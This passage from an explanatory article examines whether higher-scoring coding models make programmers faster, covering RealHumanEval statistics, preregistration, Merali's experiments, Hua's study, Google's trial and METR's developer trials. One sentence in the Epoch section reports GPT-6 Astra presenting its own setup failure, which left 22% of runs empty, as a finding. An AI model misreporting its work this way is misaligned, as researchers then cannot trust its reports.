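Mozannar and colleagues gained power by pooling the autocomplete and chat arms of each model. Comparing about 60 people with the 39 in the control arm lowers the smallest detectable difference from 111 seconds to about 88. The 50 people per arm that they originally planned would have lowered it to 86 seconds without pooling, so pooling made up for nearly all of the shortfall. However, the pooled estimate doesn't measure the effect of either form of assistance alone. If a model saved people 100 seconds through autocomplete and 20 through chat, the pooled estimate would be about 60.

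The size of the control arm matters too, because every model is compared with the same group of people working without AI. With 243 people and seven models, putting 67 people in the control arm and about 25 in each model's arm would lower the standard error of each comparison by about 9%, compared with equal arms.

Randomising each task instead of each person removes the differences between people from the comparison. Suppose that people's average speeds have a standard deviation of 120 seconds, that one person's times vary from task to task by 190 seconds, and that everyone does four tasks. The variance of a participant's average is then

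$$120^2+\frac{190^2}{4}=14{,}400+9{,}025=23{,}425$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If everyone does two tasks with AI and two without, the 14,400 drops out. Detecting a 10% difference between the two conditions then takes about 180 people in total instead of 460, provided that the effect is similar for everyone and doesn't carry over between tasks.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise notes that assigning whole developers to AI or no AI has less power than assigning single tasks. Even when tasks are randomised, estimates can be very uncertain if the work varies widely. In METR's second experiment with open-source developers, which covered more than 800 tasks, the interval for the 47 newly recruited developers ran from 15% less time with AI to 9% more.

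When a study has many models, researchers can fit one line through all of them instead of testing each separately, as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) did with 13 models. Suppose eight models are evenly spaced on some scale of quality, with 30 people each and a standard deviation of 153 seconds. A comparison of two neighbouring models can detect only a difference of at least 111 seconds, but the line can detect a steady gain of as little as 12 seconds from each model to the next, because all 240 people contribute to the slope. This works only if the gains are steady. If the first few models help a lot and the rest add nothing, the line will show a moderate gain throughout.

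### Preregistration

Researchers can reasonably analyse the same data in many ways. For time per task in RealHumanEval, they could pool the arms or not; use seconds, logarithms or medians; z-score the results or not; and include or exclude the 20 dropped participants. These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses, and researchers who try several may settle on the one with the clearest result without intending to mislead. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in which independent researchers reanalysed data from published studies with other defensible methods. They reached the same general conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the estimates closely matched the original.

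Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, researchers post on a public website a dated plan with their hypotheses, sample size, main outcome and analysis. Anyone can later compare the paper with the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues registered only their design. They disclose that they departed from it by adding GPT-4o and by recruiting fewer people than planned, which led them to pool the arms. They label all their other additional analyses exploratory.

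Pooling was a sensible response to the shortage of volunteers, which has nothing to do with which model is better. But readers can't tell whether the researchers had already seen the results for the separate arms when they decided to pool them. The plan could have prevented this doubt by including a rule, for example that the researchers would pool the two arms of each model if fewer than 40 people per arm had taken part by a certain date.

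The plan should also fix when recruitment ends. If researchers test the results after every batch of participants and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they raise the false positive rate. With five equally spaced checks, a model that has no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

### Whether to test for significance at all

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a much stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young, researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and early false positives can set a bad precedent. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. Instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant, it prefers labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", reported with the effect size and its confidence interval.

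By that standard, RealHumanEval's p-value of 0.04 for GPT-3.5 is at most suggestive. Under the stricter threshold, detecting a 10% difference with 80% power would take 390 people per arm instead of 230, or 3,120 for eight arms.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed all three days of work, compared with one without it. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and none of the others had, the p-value would have been 0.008, so a study of this size cannot meet a 0.005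 significance threshold.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for studies like theirs, because people differ too much in ability and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI. In earlier trials, for instance, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

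Such observations are useful in studies of code models too. The stray tags in CodeLlama-34b's rejected suggestions indicate that it wasn't trained to infill code, whereas a significance test could have shown only that people accepted few of its suggestions.

Large differences between people make it just as risky to draw conclusions from watching five people as from comparing two averages, so they are a poor reason to avoid testing. Watching a handful of participants can show that a problem exists. To find out whether one model saves 10% more time than another, researchers need random assignment, enough people and an interval around the estimate.

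Studies that only look for problems also need enough participants. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that happens 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 people. A rule of thumb suggested by Romero-Severson and colleagues leads to about 100, which gives only a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing it at least once.

Many studies are too small for either purpose. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies of how AI affects human performance, in fields from biology to software engineering. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal arms and times that vary as much as RealHumanEval's, a study of that size can detect a difference of about 20%. The researchers mostly described difficulties with what to measure and how far the results apply, rather than with statistics.

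McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports on such experiments state clearly what the experiments do and don't have the power to show. This matters most when a study finds no significant difference, because readers easily take that to mean there is none. If two arms of 30 people had the same average time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from 77 seconds faster to 77 seconds slower. To show that two models are about equally helpful, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, such as 5%, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. With RealHumanEval's spread of times, that would take about 1,000 people per arm.

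## Whether better benchmark scores make faster programmers

RealHumanEval's control group took 400 seconds per task on average. The table shows how much faster or slower people were with each model, next to the HumanEval score of the model's chat version. The times combine each model's autocomplete and chat groups, except for GPT-4o, which had only a chat group.

| Model | HumanEval score | Time per task compared with no model | p-value |
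|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 34.8% | 10 seconds longer | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | 41.5% | 64 seconds shorter | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 77% | 78 seconds shorter | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | higher than GPT-3.5 | 60 seconds shorter | 0.10 |

Among the first three models, programmers worked faster with the ones that scored higher. Mozannar and colleagues found the same order when they analyzed the autocomplete and chat arms separately. People with GPT-3.5 also completed the most tasks and people with CodeLlama-7b the fewest, though these differences were not significant.

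This is the study's best evidence that benchmark scores are related to how much a model helps programmers, but it isn't strong. Three models would fall in the same order as their benchmark scores one time in six by chance, and the margin of error on each time saving is at least a minute in either direction.

### Whether the gains level off

The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scores 19% higher on HumanEval than that of CodeLlama-7b, and people using it were 22.8% faster than those using the smaller model (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scores 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8.3% faster than those using CodeLlama-34b (−11.2% to 24.6%). These relative score differences correspond to about 7 and 35 benchmark points, so the second increase was five times as large but came with about a third of the gain in speed. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that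 after a certain point, higher scores may no longer bring practical benefits.

The two intervals overlap so much that each step could have made people 15% faster. The people who used CodeLlama-34b's chat version also appear in both comparisons. If those 30 or so people happened to be fast programmers, the first step's gain would look too large and the second's too small, and the gains would seem to level off when they had not.

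To test for levelling off, researchers have to subtract the second gain from the first:

$$(T_{7b}-T_{34b})-(T_{34b}-T_{3.5})=T_{7b}-2\,T_{34b}+T_{3.5}$$

T is the average time in each arm. The middle arm counts twice, so its noise counts four times in the variance. With 30 people per arm and RealHumanEval's standard deviation of 153 seconds, the standard error is

$$153\times\sqrt{\frac{1+4+1}{30}}\approx 68\text{ seconds}$$

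To detect the difference with 80% power, the first gain would have to be about 190 seconds larger than the second, nearly half the time a task took without any model. The measured difference was about 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily be noise.

The data are some evidence against a strictly proportional relationship. If 7 points made people 22.8% faster, then at the same rate 35 points should have cut their time by about three quarters, far outside the second interval. But if the true effect of the first step was at the bottom of its interval, around 3%, the second step should have saved about 14%, which fits the data well. The relationship could therefore still be proportional, provided that the first estimate was much too high.

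GPT-4o was the newest model and saved no more time than GPT-3.5, but this is weaker evidence of a plateau than it seems. The researchers recruited GPT-4o's participants later and did not randomise them together with the others. The table's comparison is also uneven, because the 78 seconds for GPT-3.5 include people who used autocomplete. Even with proper randomisation, two chat groups of about 30 people could not have ruled out a gain of more than a minute.

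### How short tasks can hide a better model

Suppose that a programmer who needs 400 seconds spends 250 of them reading the task, deciding what to do and testing the result. The model can shorten only the other 150 seconds. If it saves a share of them equal to its benchmark score, the time per task is

$$T=400-150\times\text{score}$$

In this invented example, each additional benchmark point saves the same amount of time. CodeLlama-7b would save 52 seconds, GPT-3.5 would save 115, and a model that solved every HumanEval problem would save 150. The perfect model beats GPT-3.5 by 35 seconds and CodeLlama-7b by 98, but a study with two arms of 30 people can reliably detect only differences of about 111 seconds or more. The researchers would probably find no significant difference between any two of the models and might wrongly conclude that better scores don't matter.

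Longer tasks would help if they contained more work that a model can take over, but not if they only added more to read.

### Thirteen models instead of three

With more models, researchers can look for a trend across all of them instead of comparing pairs. Merali has done this twice, each time with 13 models assigned at random, but neither experiment involved programmers or used benchmark scores as the scale. The first used training compute, the number of calculations that went into training a model. Models trained with more compute generally have higher benchmark scores.

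The first experiment, in 2024, had 300 professional translators. Each translated one short text from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic without help, then five more using a single model. The control group translated all six texts without a model. Each text took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation, and participants earned a bonus for good grades, which gave them a reason not to rush.

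Translators who used a model took 31.1% less time than the control group. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a further 12.3% reduction in time (p = 0.001) and with grades 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. At that rate, a text that took 400 seconds with one model would take about 350 seconds with a model trained on ten times the compute, and about 310 with one trained on a hundred times.

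Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first, unaided text became 21.1% faster per tenfold increase in compute, while the others became only 4.9% faster. If slower programmers also gain more, a study of experienced engineers could find almost no difference between two models even if one is much more useful to beginners.

In Merali's second experiment (2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as analysing a website test or preparing slides, which took about 26 minutes on average. Each later year of model release was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). A tenfold increase in training compute, the measure used in the first experiment, was associated with about 6% less time, but this was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31).

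The 8% may also be too high. Merali counted the people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model saved people the same 20% of their time, the fitted line would still slope downwards, because the people without AI would be at month zero with longer times than everyone at later months. Part of the 8% could therefore be the effect of having any model at all. Fitting the line to the 13 models alone would avoid this.

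The gain also depended on the kind of task. For analysis and writing, time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress. For tasks that involved several steps in other programs, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, time fell by 4.8%, which was not significant. The models could only chat, with almost no access to tools, so this result may not apply to current agents, which can do such steps themselves.

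### Better models, same quality

Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and graded their answers the same way as the participants' work. The models' grades rose by about half a point per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, and the average with AI hardly changed with the model they used (p ≈ 0.85).

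Participants with a weak model improved on its work, while those with a strong model submitted worse work than the model would have produced alone, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30.

Merali's explanation is that people can improve only on work close to their own level and pull anything better back towards it. Another possibility is that the models received the full task when they worked alone, while participants may have described it only partly or asked for help with one piece. That would also explain why the translators' grades did rise with better models, since pasting in the text gives a model nearly everything it needs.

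RealHumanEval's chat conditions more closely resembled the second experiment in this respect, so its participants may also have lost part of a better model's advantage. An interface that automatically sends the open file and the latest error might widen the gap between good and bad models, but neither RealHumanEval nor Merali's experiments tested this.

### The trend across published studies

Models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, so if better models make programmers faster, later studies should find larger effects. Maier and colleagues checked this in their meta-analysis by adding studies one at a time, in order of publication, and recalculating the average effect each time. The average settled at about 0.33 standard deviations and did not rise. They suggest that model capability may not be the main reason programmers are more productive with AI.

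This is weak evidence about models because the studies compared AI with no AI, not one model with another, and they differed in tasks, participants and measures. Laboratory experiments found much larger effects than studies of real projects, so a shift towards real projects could hide the benefit of better models. Publication year is also a poor guide to a model's age, since a study can take a year or more to appear.

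A running average also responds slowly to new results. With equal weights, if 15 results average 0.33 and the next is twice as large, the average rises only to 0.35. The confidence interval around the final figure runs from 0.09 to 0.58, so it could hide a considerable trend. Plotting each study's effect against its model's release date would test for a trend more directly, although 14 studies is a small sample.

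### A model that disappeared for 19 days

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on programmers. It compares Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, using the same people working on their own projects. The comparison was possible because a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8 until access returned on 1 July.

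Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. This benchmark gives a model real problems from existing software projects and checks its changes with the tests from the original fix. The 10.8-point lead has a wide confidence interval, from about 6.4 to 15.2 points, because the benchmark has only 731 public tasks.

Hua tracked the pull requests (proposed changes to a project on GitHub) of 297 Fable 5 users and measured the share merged within seven days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who had Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Subtracting that group's change in merge rate from the Fable 5 users' change would remove any effect common to both groups, such as merging becoming harder for everyone in late June. The Fable 5 users' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than during its suspension, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

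Fable 5's users had merged 92.7% of their pull requests before its release, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who wrote them, usually within half an hour. The merge rate therefore mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own work.

Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next in 2026, with 1,208 developers who switched. After switching, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although new models typically scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The number of pull requests merged per week, which unlike the merge rate has no upper limit, rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) compared with developers who did not switch, so a 10% gain in output is still possible.

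None of these measures tracks how long the work takes. A developer who finishes a change in 20 minutes instead of 40 may spend the time saved testing it more carefully or taking a break, and the merge count stays the same. Only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description, so this sample may not represent everyone. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ten more points on a benchmark reliably produce a large increase in finished work.

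Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. The pull requests give this some support, since after an upgrade their descriptions did not get longer and the share of new features did not rise. If this is right, the benchmark tests different abilities from the ones developers use. Harder problems make a benchmark more useful for ranking models, but developers may keep delegating the same kinds of tasks until they learn what the new model can do. A study that lasts a few weeks would miss gains that come from developers gradually handing over harder work.

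The suspension also shows that a simple ranking from GitHub data can be misleading. When Hua pooled all pull requests that named either model on seven days in July and August, developers had merged those with Opus 4.8 more often, by 2.6 points. Within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was not significant, so most of Opus 4.8's lead came from who used it and on which projects.

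### A small benchmark gap and a large effect

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a Google experiment with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of which had extra training on Google's own code and engineering records. The customised version did about 5% better on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, and 4% to 5% better on two internal benchmarks. On other coding benchmarks, its results ranged from 6% worse to 13% better.

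In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 of its users to one of two model versions without telling them which. The analysis covered seven working days. Users worked almost entirely with the two Pro models, mostly as coding agents inside the same editors. The design is the same as comparing two of RealHumanEval's arms, but with nearly 500 times as many people per model (if the groups were equal in size) and with real work instead of exercises.

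| Measure | Change with the customised model |
|---|---|
| Rounds of conversation needed per request | −23.1% |
| Time per request, from start to finish | −8.9% |
| Share of suggested blocks of code that users accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted code changes that used the agent | +11% to +14% |
| Share of accepted code that survived into the final submission | +16.8% |

These gains are much larger than the benchmark results suggest. The researchers found that the ordinary model needed many more attempts to get Google's internal build rules and imports right, knowledge that public benchmarks do not test. The internal benchmarks may have missed it too, since the customised model's advantage on them was only about 5%.

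The increase in submitted changes covers only changes made with the agent. That number would rise if people preferred the customised model and used it for work they would otherwise have done by hand, even if they submitted no more code in total. Some people in the control group noticed that their model had become worse and looked for ways to get the customised one back. They had apparently been using it before, so part of the difference may come from having to get used to another model, and that part would fade after a few weeks.

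The experiment shows that two models with similar benchmark scores can still differ considerably in how well people work with them, if the benchmarks leave out what the work requires. Votes in Copilot Arena support this, since they barely matched benchmark rankings. The experiment doesn't show that a 5% better score makes programmers 11% more productive.

### Ties on a benchmark index

A near-tie on a score that combines many benchmarks can also hide differences on individual subjects. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one such score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks it down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model for programmers by the overall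 score would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

Epoch also grades models by hand on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, only some of them programming, that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each task against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two newer models roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points fewer than Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

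With so few tasks, one or two bad results could account for much of the 17 points. No one worked with the models, so the grades can't show how long a person would need to finish the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining requirements may be the hard ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it presented these failures as a finding. A researcher who caught this would have to run the experiment again.

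Their account suggests that as benchmark scores rise, the time a task takes falls slowly at first and then sharply. While a model's work still has mistakes, someone has to read all of it and fix them, so a somewhat better model saves only some of the fixing. Once the work is reliably good enough, a person can stop checking most of it. Epoch reached this point with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt. Epoch took that task out of the test and now partly automates it.

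If programming works like this, programmers could speed up only slightly over a wide range of benchmark scores, then suddenly speed up on one kind of task after another. A study of a few models would show either a plateau or a jump, depending on the models' benchmark scores, and a straight line fitted to the results would not capture either pattern.

### What a study costs compared with a benchmark

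Benchmarks used to be far cheaper than experiments with people, and HumanEval still is, because it has only 164 short problems. Benchmarks for current models can cost much more. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it ran Claude Fable 5.2 on its set of nine evaluations. The model generated 275 million tokens, and that output alone would cost $11,000 at the list price of $40 per million.

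RealHumanEval's gift cards cost about $3,600. Merali's translators earned $10 each plus up to $12 in bonuses, so 300 of them cost between $3,000 and $6,600. These sums leave out the researchers' time, which is probably the larger expense. Writing and piloting tasks, recruiting people and checking their data take months, whereas a benchmark runs mostly unattended.

| | Static benchmark | User study such as RealHumanEval |
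|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little for HumanEval; about $11,000 for a long run with an expensive model | $15 per participant, about $3,600 in total, plus months of researchers' time |
| Speed | Hours or days after a model comes out | Weeks or months, much of it spent finding participants |
| Repeatability | Anyone can run the same problems again while the model is available | New participants will give somewhat different results; two of the seven models had left their host before publication |
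| Realism | The model works alone from a complete description | Real people, but with short exercises in an unfamiliar editor |
| Sensitivity to small differences | About 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks | About 111 seconds, or 28%, between two arms of 30 people |
| Lifespan | Until the leading models all score near the top | Until better models replace the ones in the study |

Both sensitivity figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but they are in different units. Nobody knows how many seconds a six-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to, so a benchmark can reliably detect a difference that matters little to programmers.

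User study results go out of date faster than benchmark problems do. Mozannar and colleagues explain that they left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest CodeLlama model because neither existed when they ran the study. Both had come out by the time they wrote this explanation. They could have added the new models to a benchmark in an afternoon, but adding them to the user study would have required 30 more participants per model, plus new participants in some of the existing arms to keep the comparison fair.

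A study can stay useful for longer if its models span a wide range of benchmark scores, because the relationship between score and programmers' speed may still hold after people stop using those models. If the researchers publish each model's score alongside the times of the participants who used it, a later team can add a new model and check whether it fits the same relationship.

A company that only wants to choose between two models can use a benchmark to rule out one that is clearly worse, as CodeLlama-7b was. But Google's experiment suggests that similar scores are a poor reason to call two models equal. Detecting a 10% difference in speed would take about 460 people if each uses only one model, and paying them at RealHumanEval's rate would cost $6,900.

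## Randomising programmers' own work

RealHumanEval's participants solved exercises that someone else had written, in code they had never seen. Most professional programmers work on the same software for years, and their tasks arise from its history. To study that kind of work, researchers can ask programmers to list tasks they already planned to do, then randomly decide for each task whether they may use AI. The programmers work on their own code and to their own standards, with or without AI.

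METR did this in early 2025, in the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

### From a list of tasks to a measured time

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer first listed real work on the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. One task was to fix a function that divides text into sentences. It turned "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences because it treated each extra exclamation mark as a sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A simulated coin flip then put the task in the group without AI. The developer fixed the bug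 in 24 minutes and submitted the change to the project, where another developer typically reviews such changes. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they worked before the review and how long they spent on corrections afterwards. This fix took no time to correct after review.

Developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not affect what counted as a task. Had they listed their work afterwards, they might have recorded one large job done with AI as three small ones, each of which would look quick. METR also used the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI to adjust for task difficulty.

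On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. METR gave most of them a subscription to the editor Cursor and basic training, and they mainly used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they couldn't use language models even for autocomplete, though they could still use search engines. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. In about a sixth of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labelled, the developer didn't use it.

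### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected AI to shorten them. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the table shows how long it would take with AI, according to each group's estimate and the trial's result.

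| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 62 |
| The 16 developers, forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| The 16 developers, estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured in the trial | 119 |

The slowdown is not very certain, since its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is much better established, because the 20% saving they believed in is about five standard errors from the measured result on the regression's logarithmic scale.

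The developers knew fairly well which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to compare each task with an imagined version that they never did. Some also found working with AI less effortful, which is easy to mistake for working faster. One participant, who maintains a large JavaScript project, wrote afterwards that getting the model to produce many similar tests had felt like a game and was more fun than writing them, but probably no quicker. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

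METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, checked and cleaned up the model's output (9% of their time) and waited for it (4%). They also spent somewhat more time with nothing happening on screen. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was similar whether measured by the length of the recording (25%) or by the developers' own reports (24%).

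### Explanations and objections

METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Most of them concern how well the models of the time suited expert developers. The developers already knew what to do, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert. The projects were large and old, with many unwritten rules. One developer said the model didn't know that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that this sort of knowledge was hard to put into a prompt. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One of them "wasted at least an hour" on a task with AI before deleting everything and writing the code by hand.

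None of this explains why the developers kept using AI when they were free to stop. METR attributes their continued use to optimism, since they believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time.

These explanations are tentative because 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably. Objections to the result itself are easier to check.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the trial contains no sign that a few more hours of practice would have helped. Leaving out each developer's first few AI tasks made little difference to the result. In the original analysis, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours, and AI had slowed that person down. With both included, the gain for experienced users was roughly zero. Two people are too few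 to settle whether long practice helps.

Others objected to the hourly pay because it gave developers no reason to hurry. METR had considered paying a bonus for each completed task, but developers could then have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards. The pay was the same with and without AI, so it would bias the comparison only if it slowed developers more in one condition than in the other.

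Chance is another possible explanation. The JavaScript maintainer had forecast 30 minutes for a task that took more than four hours with AI. The coin flips assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group, and comparing average times directly shows a 34% slowdown. Adjusting for the forecasts reduces this to 19%. Tasks that take much longer than expected can land in either group by chance, and the width of the confidence interval reflects this.

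Developers also left some tasks unfinished, which could distort the result if they avoided hard tasks when AI was forbidden. Among those who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. Developers rarely cheated, using AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings where the rules forbade it.

The choice of tasks is a stronger objection. One participant later said they had avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Developers who rely heavily on AI may also have declined to take part, as METR acknowledged at the time. Both effects would make AI look less useful than it was. Most of the work also took place in February and March 2025, before stronger models such as Claude Opus 4 came out. METR concluded that the trial shows how early-2025 tools affected experts working on large projects they knew well, but provides little evidence about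 beginners, new projects or later models.

### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Ten developers came back from the original trial and 47 were new. They worked on 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the original trial, and supplied more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

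METR again gives the change in time, so a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. For the returning developers the change was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 82 minutes with it, but anything from 62 to 109 is plausible. For the new developers the change was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates are negative, unlike the +19% in the first trial, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

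The shift from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, since the two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart if treated as independent. Better tools are the obvious explanation, and METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and the experiment had changed in other ways, so METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

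### Missing developers and missing tasks

Fewer developers were willing to do half their work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Those who refused probably expected to gain the most from AI, and the experiment has no data on them.

When METR asked the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

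Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and half the time on the other 40. AI would save 23% of the time across all 100 tasks, but if the developer submits only the 60 tasks where AI helps less, the experiment will measure 5%. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for the tasks left out.

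A few developers also didn't finish some of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they skipped the hardest ones, the measured time for work without AI would be too short. All of these problems make the measured benefit of AI too small, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

That inference depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong about AI's effect by nearly 40 percentage points. TFD (2026) checked this using the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across all developers, AI reduced the time taken by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts seem somewhat informative,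 though TFD gives no confidence intervals and picked the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones that gained most, which gave a saving of about 20%. This guess is deliberately high. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of tasks they withheld was probably smaller.

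Time-keeping also became unreliable. If a developer gives an agent one task and works on another by hand for 40 minutes while it runs, logging 40 minutes for each task records 80 minutes of work in 40 minutes. Logging only the time spent prompting and checking the agent might give five minutes for the first task, but requires developers to track short interruptions. Both rules are defensible, and the measured effect of AI depends heavily on which one developers follow. This mattered much less in early 2025, when most developers supervised a single assistant.

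METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to decline to take part or to withhold tasks. Some developers said that when they had agents they chose different kinds of work or wrote more tests and documentation, so even an accurately measured difference in time might not reflect the difference in what they produced.

### What METR proposed instead

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Each one avoids some of these problems at a price.

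| Approach | What it would fix | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold back tasks | More money per hour, and less room for long projects |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can choose which tasks to submit | The task is no longer the programmer's own work |
| Assigning whole developers to AI or no AI | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | Even more people refuse, and power is lower |
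| Data from normal work, such as changes on GitHub | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose for themselves whether to use it |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can reach people who refuse experiments | People misjudge their own speed |
| Tests of agents working alone | No participants needed | They measure the agent without the programmer |

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The follow-up experiment had found time savings of 4% and 18%, and the larger saving makes a person only about 1.2 times as fast.

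The two results differ more than they should, but they don't measure quite the same thing. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may count the days it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though they would never have built it without AI. METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even these estimates may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

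METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect, or their work may have suited AI less. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may well be keener on AI than most.

### Laboratory and field results

Before 2025, most controlled experiments with set tasks had found that AI saves time: 56% in the one by Peng and colleagues, and about 21% in the Google trial by Paradis and colleagues. Maier and colleagues compared the settings in their meta-analysis, with each effect in standard deviations:

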